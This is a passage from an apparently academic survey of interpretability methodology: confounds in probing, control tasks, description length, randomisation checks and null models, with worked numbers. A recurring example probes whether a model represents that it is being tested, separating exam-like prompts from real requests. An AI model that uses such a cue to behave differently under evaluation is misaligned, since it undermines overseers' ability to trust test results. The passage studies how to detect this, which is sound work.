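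Researchers rely on this kind of reasoning when they expect a probe that did well on held-out reviews to do well on the next thousand from the same source. If the probe were going to do badly on the new reviews, its earlier results would probably have been the same. One reply is that the critics have misidentified the nearest world in which the belief is false. If the rubbish were not in the basement, perhaps it would be because its owner had forgotten to take it out. But the story can easily be given details that block this reply, and the examples are good evidence that not all knowledge has to be sensitive.

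They weaken the argument about probes less, because that argument assumes that nothing else rules out the confound. The person at the chute knows from long experience that bags hardly ever snag. If the chute jammed every week, nobody would say that this person knew where the bag was. A researcher may also appeal to experience, for example by citing many similar studies in which matching the layout made no difference. Without such a record, the confound remains a serious possibility.

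### Severity

Sensitivity is all or nothing, but a confound usually only changes how likely a result is. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2024) offers a standard that comes in degrees. She holds that a claim has evidence only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found a flaw in the claim if there were one. She calls this probability the test's severity. Severity is a property of the test and its outcome, not of anyone's state of mind.

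How severe a test is can depend on how the researcher describes the result. Suppose a probe for profession correctly classifies 97 per cent of a balanced sample of 1,000 biographies. If the researcher reports only that the probe did better than guessing, the test is not at all severe with regard to gender, because a probe that used only gender would almost certainly have passed. But such a probe would score about 88 per cent, within a point or two, so the test is very severe in that respect if the reported result is 97 per cent. The same score may do little to rule out other confounds, such as the names of hospital departments.

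Severity also depends on the whole procedure, including attempts the researcher does not report. Mayo (2025) warns that flexible methods make it easy to find impressive but spurious effects. Suppose a probe on any one layer has a 5 per cent chance of passing some threshold by luck, and a researcher tries all 80 layers of a model and reports the best. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one passed by luck would be 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98 per cent. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

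*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for interpretability claims that an experiment could refute, and finds that many current explanations of models' inner workings don't meet that standard.

### An example with numbers

Probabilities can show how much a result supports a claim when a confound could also produce that result. Suppose a researcher considers three possibilities: the model represents the target, with or without the confound; only the confound is present; or neither is present. All the numbers in this example are invented.

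| | Before E | Probability of E | After E | Probability of passing the control | After passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model represents the target | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Confound alone | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |

To update on E, the researcher multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of E under that hypothesis, which gives 0.38, 0.19 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.61, gives the probabilities after E. The claim's probability rises from 0.40 to about 0.62, so E is evidence for it.

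But E does not favor the claim over its rival. The odds between them stayed at 2 to 1 because each made E equally likely. The confound also became more probable, rising from 0.20 to 0.31, with all of the gain coming from "neither". Alspector-Kelly describes the same effect in a zoo example, where seeing the stripes makes it slightly more likely that the animal is a painted mule, since a painted mule would certainly have them. Evidence can therefore support a claim without deciding between it and a rival that predicts the same thing.

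Repeating the experiment does not solve the problem. A second positive result with the same probabilities would raise the probability of the claim to 0.66, and further positive results could never raise it above two thirds. Caution is therefore warranted when a finding holds up across many models or data sets that all share the same confound.

Unlike repeating the experiment, a control can help distinguish the claim from the confound. The researcher might test the probe on real requests that look like exam questions and on test prompts that look like casual messages. In the example, the probe passes with a probability of 0.90 if the model represents the target and 0.05 if it does not. Passing is then 18 times as likely under the claim as under the confound, so the odds rise from 2:1 to 36:1, and the probability of the claim rises to about 0.97. (This assumes that E and the control result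 are independent given which possibility is true.) If a probe that relied on the confound would pass half the time, passing would raise the probability of the claim only to 0.78. Even a strict control is evidence only against the confounds it can detect, so the researcher may have to test for others.

The starting probabilities also matter. If the confound alone had a probability of 0.01 and the claim 0.59, E would raise the claim's probability to about 0.92 without any control. That may be enough for someone who cares only about how probable the claim is, but the claim has not been tested against the confound. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, distinguishes highly probable claims from well-tested ones. Here the high probability depends on the researcher's judgement that the confound is rare, which may be wrong.

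With the numbers in the table, failing the control would lower the claim's probability from 0.62 to about 0.15, because a model that represents the target would nearly always have passed. If such a model would have passed only 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because the signal was weak, failing would lower the probability only to 0.55. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns models' explanations of their own behaviour, requires a positive result to pass its control before it can support a causal claim, but takes a failed control to show only that this particular experiment did not provide the evidence. A common example is an ablation in which a researcher removes part of a network and nothing changes. The network may still represent the property, spread over parts that the researcher left in place, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal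 Claims* (2026) notes.

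## Probes that learn the task themselves

One confound comes from the probe's own training. Suppose a network's hidden states only identified each word, with one code for "the", another for "cat" and so on. A flexible probe could still learn from its training labels that the code for "the" goes with *determiner* and the code for "cat" with *noun*. Testing the probe on held-out sentences would not reveal the problem, because most of their words would also appear in the training data. The probe would have learned the grammar from the human labels, using the network only to tell words apart.

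### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn like this. They studied ELMo, a language model with an older design than the transformer, on about 40,000 sentences in which annotators had given every word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags coming up more often.
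2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. If "cat" draws *preposition*, it is a preposition everywhere.
3. Train a new probe of the same design to predict these random tags from the same hidden states.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the original probe. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. The results for ELMo's first layer, in percentages, were as follows.

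| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The accuracies of the linear probe and the large network differ by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the random tags. The large network can memorise so much that its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Cutting it to 10 hidden units lowered its accuracy by 12.2 points on the random tags and hardly at all on the real ones. Dropout, a popular way of restraining probes by switching off random units during training, did not help.

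Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, but does not prove that it did. Linear probes can memorise tags too. ELMo's states have 1,024 entries, so a linear probe with 45 outputs has about 46,000 weights, enough to learn most of the random tags.

Selectivity also reversed the ranking of two layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would give probes a small advantage there even if that layer did not represent part of speech any better. Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) likewise questions the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe.

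### The objection from information theory

Hewitt and Liang asked whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call this choice a "false dichotomy". They treat probing as estimating the mutual information I(Z; h) between a property and a hidden state, which is the measure Harding uses. Weaker probes underestimate it more, so on this view researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex.

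The argument continues with the data-processing inequality, by which hidden states hold no more information about Z than the input does. For an input x and any function f,

I(Z; f(x)) ≤ I(Z; x).

If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, a function also leads back from the states to the sentence, and the inequality applies in that direction too. BERT's hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about the grammar of a sentence as the sentence itself does, and we would learn something about English from a perfect probe but nothing about BERT. Restricting the probe lowers its score without changing the amount of information in the states.

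Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. The best solution to it is a lookup table that returns whatever tag a word had in training, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. But learning words one at a time is part of learning a language. The random tags also remove ambiguity, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control.

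Pimentel and colleagues' experiments exposed a difficulty for their own position. Using deep networks as probes, they compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, and the probe's remaining loss was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 bits with fastText. But in six of the eleven languages, BERT did no better than fastText or slightly worse. Those results cannot reflect the true amount of information, because BERT's states determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. The information was present, but the probes failed to extract it from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need a precise definition of ease of extraction, and they accept that a network may make information easier to extract.

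The two approaches may differ less in practice than the argument implies. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes Zhu and Rudzicz's 2020 result that, if researchers compute selectivity from prediction loss instead of accuracy, its estimation error is closely related to that of Pimentel and colleagues' comparison with a baseline.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers one way to measure ease of extraction. In its setup, Alice must send the labels to Bob, who already has the hidden states, in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 bits when p is 0.99. Bob also needs the probe, so the total has to include the bits for sending it.

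In the online version of the method, Alice and Bob train identical probes as the labels arrive. With K possible labels and a first block of t₁ examples, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K + the cost of each later block,

where the probe that predicts each block has trained on all the earlier ones. The first block is 0.1 per cent of the data, and the amount sent so far then roughly doubles at each step. A simple rule that a probe can learn from a few examples makes most of the later labels cheap. Random tags stay expensive for longer, because each new word brings a tag that no rule predicts. Another version of the method charges directly for the information in the probe's weights.

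Voita and Titov applied both versions to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's control task and a probe with two large hidden layers. The code lengths below are for the online version, in thousands of bits.

| Hidden states | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before any context | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
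| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags took far more bits to send. Voita and Titov tried ten sizes of probe on these vectors. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags had a shorter code length with all ten. Code length also varied less when they changed the random seed, while accuracy varied enough to reverse the order of the two upper layers.

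Description length ranks ELMo's first layer above the second for part of speech, while selectivity ranks the second higher. Description length also depends on how the probe learns, so changing the training algorithm can change the result. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes this dependence for the online version. Still, the method measures how much learning a given kind of probe needed, which accuracy does not.

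### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, respond to the same problem by changing the definition of information. An intercepted message in code contains full information about the enemy's plans, but it is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a class V of permitted decoders:

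I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h).

Here H_V(Z | h) is the lowest expected loss any decoder in V can achieve given h, and H_V(Z) is the lowest without h. If V contains every possible decoder, the difference H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h) is ordinary mutual information.

Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality. Suppose the input is two random bits and the property is whether they differ. The input determines the property, so their mutual information is 1 bit. But a logistic probe on the two bits minimizes its expected loss by giving every input a probability of one half, so the usable information for such probes is zero. If a layer computes whether the bits differ and stores the answer in a single entry of its hidden state, the usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but the layer has done a computation that the probe could not.

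A restricted probe estimates the information that decoders of its kind can use, which answers the objection that such a probe measures nothing. *Conditional probing* (2021) adapts this measure to find what hidden states add to a baseline. However, the definition of usable information does not specify which class of decoders a researcher should choose.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have the same form as the part of the network that reads the hidden states. They built a probe in the form of an attention head, a unit that determines how much each word draws on the others, and trained it to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. From BERT's best layer, it extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about that structure, compared with 23 bits for a more restricted probe of the type that earlier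 researchers had used. An attention head could therefore find most of the structure, but none of BERT's own heads produced weights that closely resembled grammatical trees. The structure may be spread across several heads, or BERT may not use this information in its attention at all.

### What a linear probe's success means

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of a model's activations. If it succeeds, any other processing the task requires was already done by the model or already reflected in its input. Success with a large neural network as the probe is less informative, because the probe could have done some of that processing itself.

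Whether a linear probe is the right test depends on which part of the model uses the hidden state. A transformer's final layer turns hidden states into token scores with a matrix, so a linear probe there has the same form as the component it stands in for, which is a principled reason to prefer it. The case is weaker earlier in the network, where attention modules and MLPs also begin by multiplying the state by a matrix but then apply non-linear functions. Preferring linear probes in those layers is a convention, justified only to the extent that the linear representation hypothesis holds.

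The evidence for that hypothesis is mixed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, but reports no known example of a pretrained large language model that stores a variable affecting its output in such a form. It also discusses a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers at first needed non-linear probes to find whether each square was black, white or empty, but Neel Nanda later succeeded with linear probes by labelling the pieces as the current player's or the opponent's. The non-linear probes had probably computed the colours by combining whose piece was on each square with whose turn it was. A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher has described the property differently from the way the network encodes it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*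 (2026) warns against treating such a failure as evidence that the information is absent.

Researchers can sometimes avoid choosing between linear and non-linear probes by running both. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a small non-linear network did only slightly better than a linear probe on some models and worse on others, so the study's conclusion did not depend on using only linear probes.

Interventions have the same problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write that researchers never resolved the dispute over probes and that it returns when they test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Such tests use a function to translate between hidden states and the algorithm's variables. With a flexible enough function, Sutter and colleagues could match an algorithm to language models that could not do the task.

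### Recent control tasks

Control tasks remain common, but their designs affect what they can detect. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual benchmark its own random answer from A to D, and used cross-validation to test its probes on questions outside their training sets. No probe can predict random answers to questions it wasn't trained on, so control accuracy should stay near 25 per cent however flexible the probe is. Hewitt and Liang's control can detect memorising only because the same words appear in both training and test sentences.

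*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that more closely matches the suspected shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves their link with position but breaks any other. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B that position alone cannot explain.

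Other researchers do not use control tasks. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) reports description length instead of accuracy, partly because probes can perform well on random labels. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count characters, argues that memorising words would not help with its task and that a single linear layer has little capacity. The first argument is stronger, because Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned so many random tags. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tests probes that subtract one class's average state from another's, as Nguyen and colleagues' do, on data they were not trained on. It points out that capacity is not the main concern for such probes, so other controls matter more.

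### Confounds that random labels do not detect

A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the target property. Barez and colleagues, who still present selectivity as the standard check, therefore go too far when they write that a high value indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". A probe that detected only gender in a balanced sample of Klein's biographies would score about 88 per cent on profession and about 50 per cent on random labels, which have no connection with gender. Its selectivity would be 38 points, higher than any in Hewitt and Liang's table. A probe that separated test prompts from real requests by their exam-like layout would also pass this check.

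Random labels are unrelated to every property of the input, including the nuisance attributes, so a control that uses them can show that a probe needed some regularity in the hidden states, but not which one. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) therefore adds a second control when probing for signs that a model has seen a benchmark before. This control is the best classifier that a researcher can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts being compared.

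Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives two more reasons why a probe's accuracy may not show what a model represents. A probe may also reach high accuracy on a network with random weights, and the model may not use what the probe decodes. A selective probe can have either problem. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) observes that a control task also doesn't help to interpret a probe that fails, because the property may be present but too weak to detect with the available data.

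## Results that survive when trained weights are randomised

A simple way to check an interpretability method is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and run the method again on the same inputs. This keeps the architecture but destroys what the network has learned. The random network serves as a null model, a comparison case built to lack what the researcher claims to have found.

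Suppose an attribution map highlights a dog's head in a photograph, and a researcher concludes that the classifier has learned to recognise heads. If a network with random weights produces nearly the same map, the map does not support that conclusion, because the researcher would have seen a highlighted head even if the classifier had learned nothing.

### Attribution maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on several popular attribution methods. Their largest network was Inception v3, which classifies photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, from the output back to the input, and computed new maps at each stage.

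| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the rate at which the class score changes with each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at a late layer to make a coarse map | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
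| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient, but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map | Almost no change |

The last two methods failed the test because their maps stayed the same even when no trained weights were left. Guided backpropagation maps also look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

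A very small network shows how edges can appear in a map without any learning. It slides one filter of 3 × 3 weights across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the border, the gradient for a pixel is

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₉w₉,

where w₁ to w₉ are the filter's weights. Each a is 1 if the filter gives a positive result at the corresponding position around the pixel, and 0 otherwise. In a uniform patch of sky, the a's follow the same pattern everywhere, so every pixel gets the same value. The pattern changes at the edge of a roof, so the edge stands out even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

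For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the rank correlation between Inception v3's maps before and after randomisation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But when the researchers ignored the signs of the values, the maps stayed similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. Both methods multiply by the input, so the zero-valued pixels of a black background stay zero whatever the gradients are, and a handwritten digit on that background keeps its shape.

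In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. These networks were no more accurate than chance on new images. Their gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and integrated gradients still showed its outline. An analyst could easily have taken these maps as explanations of a working classifier. This null model is closer to an ordinary network than one with random weights is, because it was trained on the same images and lacks only the connection between images and correct labels.

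### Objections to the randomisation tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images confounded the first test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight it, and a random network may respond to it too. Similar maps would then result from the task and would not show that the method is insensitive to the weights.

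They therefore designed tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from a particular group, in this case the espresso. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random one. So guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, and the original study overstated its result by calling the method independent of the model. But this doesn't show that its maps of ordinary photographs reflect what the network has learned. If a photograph contains only a dog, a map that highlights the dog may look the same for a trained network and a random one.

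Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how researchers compare the maps. One common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. It includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that filled its maps with random dots would therefore pass easily. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

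Their other objection is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to a certain pixel, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a correct map will give that pixel no importance before or after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of an image classifier and found that the surface of a lake remained unimportant while the outline of a fish remained important. In networks with connections that bypass some layers, randomising one layer may hardly change the output, in which case a correct map should hardly change either. This objection explains similarities at the early stages of the test, but not why guided backpropagation maps stayed the same at the last stage, when the lower layers were random too.

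Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with another common check, in which researchers cover the regions a map ranks as important and measure how much the class score falls. Guided backpropagation did far better on this second check than the plain gradient or integrated gradients, almost the reverse of its result under randomisation. The two checks test different claims. A method that always marked the edges of the main object might do well on the second check, because the classifier needs to see the object, but it would still reveal nothing about what this classifier had learned.

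Researchers still use the randomisation test, but more cautiously. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of whether an explanation reflects the model. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary check and acknowledges its shortcomings. Its results depend heavily on the choice of similarity measure. When researchers randomised the last three layers of a classifier, one method's maps had a similarity to the originals of about 1.00 by rank correlation but 0.45 to 0.56 by SSIM. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a method to count as an explanation. Given the espresso experiment, even a failure is best read as a result about a method on a certain kind of image.

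### Maps of models with a planted cue

Randomising a network's weights removes everything it learned, but researchers often want to test for one learned behaviour, such as whether an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built a null model for this kind of question in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some networks on images in which a cue, such as a tag, stripes or a blurred background, always appeared with one class, and trained others on images without that link.

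To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had not assigned to that class and counted how many moved into the class. They considered a network reliant on the cue if more than 85 per cent moved, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent moved for every cue.

The attribution maps could reveal a visible cue, such as a tag or stripes, if the researcher already suspected it and looked at images containing it. They were less effective at revealing a blurred background. They could also highlight a cue that the network did not rely on, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses the tag.

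Someone who does not suspect a cue may look only at images without one, and on those images the maps from the two kinds of network were too similar to expose the problem reliably. The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw attribution maps, some other kinds of explanation, and some only the classifier's predictions. When participants had no warning about possible cues, none of the explanations helped them detect the problem. Even with a warning, the attribution maps did not help. The only effective method measures a network's dependence on a concept the user specifies, and it worked only for visible cues.

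*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations of the two kinds of network, and argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues after all.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders can also give impressive results on networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several alternatives:

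- models with random weights that had the same average and spread as the trained ones, with or without randomising the token embeddings;
- the models as they were before training;
- trained models in which every token received a new random embedding each time it occurred.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, described 100 directions from each autoencoder. To score a description, the researchers gave it to Llama with passages in which they had marked some tokens, and Llama judged whether the marked tokens activated the direction. A good description let Llama tell correct marks from incorrect ones, which produced a high AUROC.

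In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks were so close that their curves overlapped. The autoencoders also rebuilt the hidden states of both networks similarly well. In the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones. When tokens had no consistent embedding, scores were near chance even though the other weights were trained.

The high scores in random networks may have come from directions that are active on only a single word. If a direction is active only on the word "cat", then "the word cat" describes it accurately. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers encode more abstract concepts. In random models, it was generally lower and did not increase with depth. The autoencoders found different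 things in the two kinds of network, but the average scores did not reflect this.

Random weights can preserve this kind of structure. Suppose a hidden state is a weighted sum of concept directions,

h = Dz + noise,

where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wh = (WD)z + W × noise.

The directions have changed, but z has not, so an autoencoder may still recover z. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which explanation matters more.

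These results do not show that autoencoders find only trivial features in trained models. Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion, citing an earlier chess study in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. But a high average score does not establish that a model has learned the concepts in the descriptions. Evidence that a direction responds to a concept across many different words would help support a claim about that direction.

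### The dead salmon

In a well-known neuroscience experiment, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using standard statistical methods, they found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the pictures. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and when researchers test each one without correcting for the number of tests, some will seem to respond by chance.

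Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem, since attribution, probing, autoencoders and even causal methods can all produce plausible explanations of random networks. They propose a significance test. For a probe, the researcher first measures its accuracy on the trained network. They then randomise the network B times, fit a new probe each time and calculate

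p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1).

The null hypothesis is that the trained network is just one more member of the random group. If that were true, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5 per cent of the time.

The number of random networks limits how small p can be. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and the trained network reaches it only by scoring higher than all 20. If one random network scores as high, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 random networks, the minimum is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Even this may not be low enough for a researcher who tests every layer. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, so the simplest correction for multiple tests divides 0.05 by 12 and requires a p-value of at most about 0.0042. That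 would take at least 239 random networks.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to BERT, using 20 random networks. For sentiment, they fitted linear probes to the average hidden state of each film review. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on random networks at any layer, although the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. For part of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from random networks, and their advantage over those networks was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common tag.

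The researchers also re-examined a claim by Gurnee and Tegmark that language models represent where places are. They fitted probes to predict latitude and longitude from the hidden states for place names in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. This time they randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² of 0.45, and probes on the last random layer reached 0.38. (The first version of the paper gave 0.12 for the embeddings, which contradicted its statement that the random layers had lowered R² to 0.38.) In the final layers, probes did better on the trained model than on the versions with random layers.

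Much of the geography was therefore available from the embeddings, which the model learned during training. This null model keeps those embeddings, so it can test only what the later layers contribute. Beating 0.38 would not be enough to show that those layers make location easier to read. If the trained layers brought R² to 0.42, for example, they would have preserved more of the information than random layers do, but location would be no easier to read than it was in the embeddings.

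### What random networks leave in place

The comparison with the salmon is misleading in one respect, because a random network's hidden states contain information about its input, often in a form that a simple probe can read. The salmon's brain contained no information about the pictures, so any apparent response was an accident. The 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues mentions earlier work in which random networks helped to remove noise from photographs and fill in missing parts without any other training images. When a probe succeeds on random networks, the property usually is decodable from their hidden states, but it is a mistake to conclude that training put it there.

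A trained network may therefore still represent a property even when probes for it do no better than they do on random networks. In Elazar and colleagues' experiment, removing part-of-speech information from BERT's final hidden states harmed its word predictions far more than removing random directions did. Méloux and colleagues could distinguish BERT from random networks on part of speech at some layers, but the final layer was not one of them. The two studies used different text, but their results are compatible. A random network can preserve enough information about each word for a probe to predict its part of speech, and a trained network can preserve the same information and also use it. Méloux and colleagues accept that part-of-speech information survives random layers.

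Comparing a trained network with a randomised one can also miss real differences between them. A probe that memorises each word's tag, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, can score well on the randomised network too, which leaves the trained network little room to score higher.

Doing better than random networks is informative, but it rules out only a remote alternative. Researchers usually need to exclude another property that the network may have learned. Suppose a probe for whether a model is being tested has an AUROC of 0.95 on the trained model and less than 0.80 on each of 100 random networks. The p-value is 0.0099, so the architecture and input alone are very unlikely to explain the result. But training could also have made exam-like layout easier to read, and a probe that detected only layout might have produced exactly the same numbers. In Mayo's terms, the comparison is a severe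 test of the claim that training made a difference, but not at all a severe test of the claim that the model represents whether it is being tested.

How much the test can establish depends on the null model. Méloux and colleagues suggest several others, including partly trained networks and randomly rotated hidden states. Rotation does not help test an ordinary linear probe, because a probe refitted to the rotated states can get the same score with correspondingly rotated weights. Every null result then equals the observed one, so p is always 1. A partly trained network is a stricter comparison, since it may already have learned simple properties such as layout, but the researcher has to check which ones.

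The best null model would match the trained network in everything except the claimed property. The X-ray networks came close, because the researchers chose which ones would learn to rely on a tag and then confirmed that they did by adding the tag to new images. A similar check on the claim that a language model represents being tested would require training a second model that learned about exam layout but not about tests, and finding a way to confirm this without using the probe in question.

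## What the input alone already predicts

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) probed Meta's Llama-2 models for the locations of places, using some names like "Iowa's Dallas County". A probe that learns from its training labels which latitude goes with "Iowa" will place this county fairly well, even if the model's activations carry only the text of the name. A researcher can check for this by training a simple predictor on the text alone and measuring how well it predicts the locations.

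### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that a predictor can reach from a stated simple description of the input, such as counts of the letter sequences in a name. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

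U is 0 for a probe at the floor, 1 for a probe at the ceiling, and negative for a probe below the floor. If the ceiling is 0.90, a raw score of 0.75 gives a U of 0.50 when the floor is 0.60, but 0.81 when the floor is 0.10.

For a quantity T scored by R², the floor is

1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

where O is the simple description and Var(T | O) is the variation in T that remains once O is known. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. By the data-processing inequality, no probe on the hidden states can beat the ceiling. A probe can fall below the floor, though, because the hidden states may have lost something that the simple description contains.

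Researchers can calculate these values exactly only if they know how the data arose, so the values of U for published probes are approximate. Garg estimated the floor for each probe by training several linear and non-linear predictors on the probe's own training examples and keeping the best, and set the ceiling to 1. That ceiling can make a positive U too low, while a poorly fitted floor makes it too high.

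### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or the board, and then probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. Their best linear probes were right just under 80 per cent of the time, and their best non-linear probes were right 98.3 per cent of the time. They took the non-linear result as a sign that the network had formed a representation of the board.

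Much of the board is predictable without working out any flips. A square is empty if nobody has played there, and many discs keep the colour they started with. Garg tried three descriptions of the moves, each including the one before, and compared them with newly trained probes. The linear probes scored 0.74 and the non-linear probes scored 0.89.

| What the description contains | Floor | U, linear probe | U, non-linear probe |
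|---|---|---|---|
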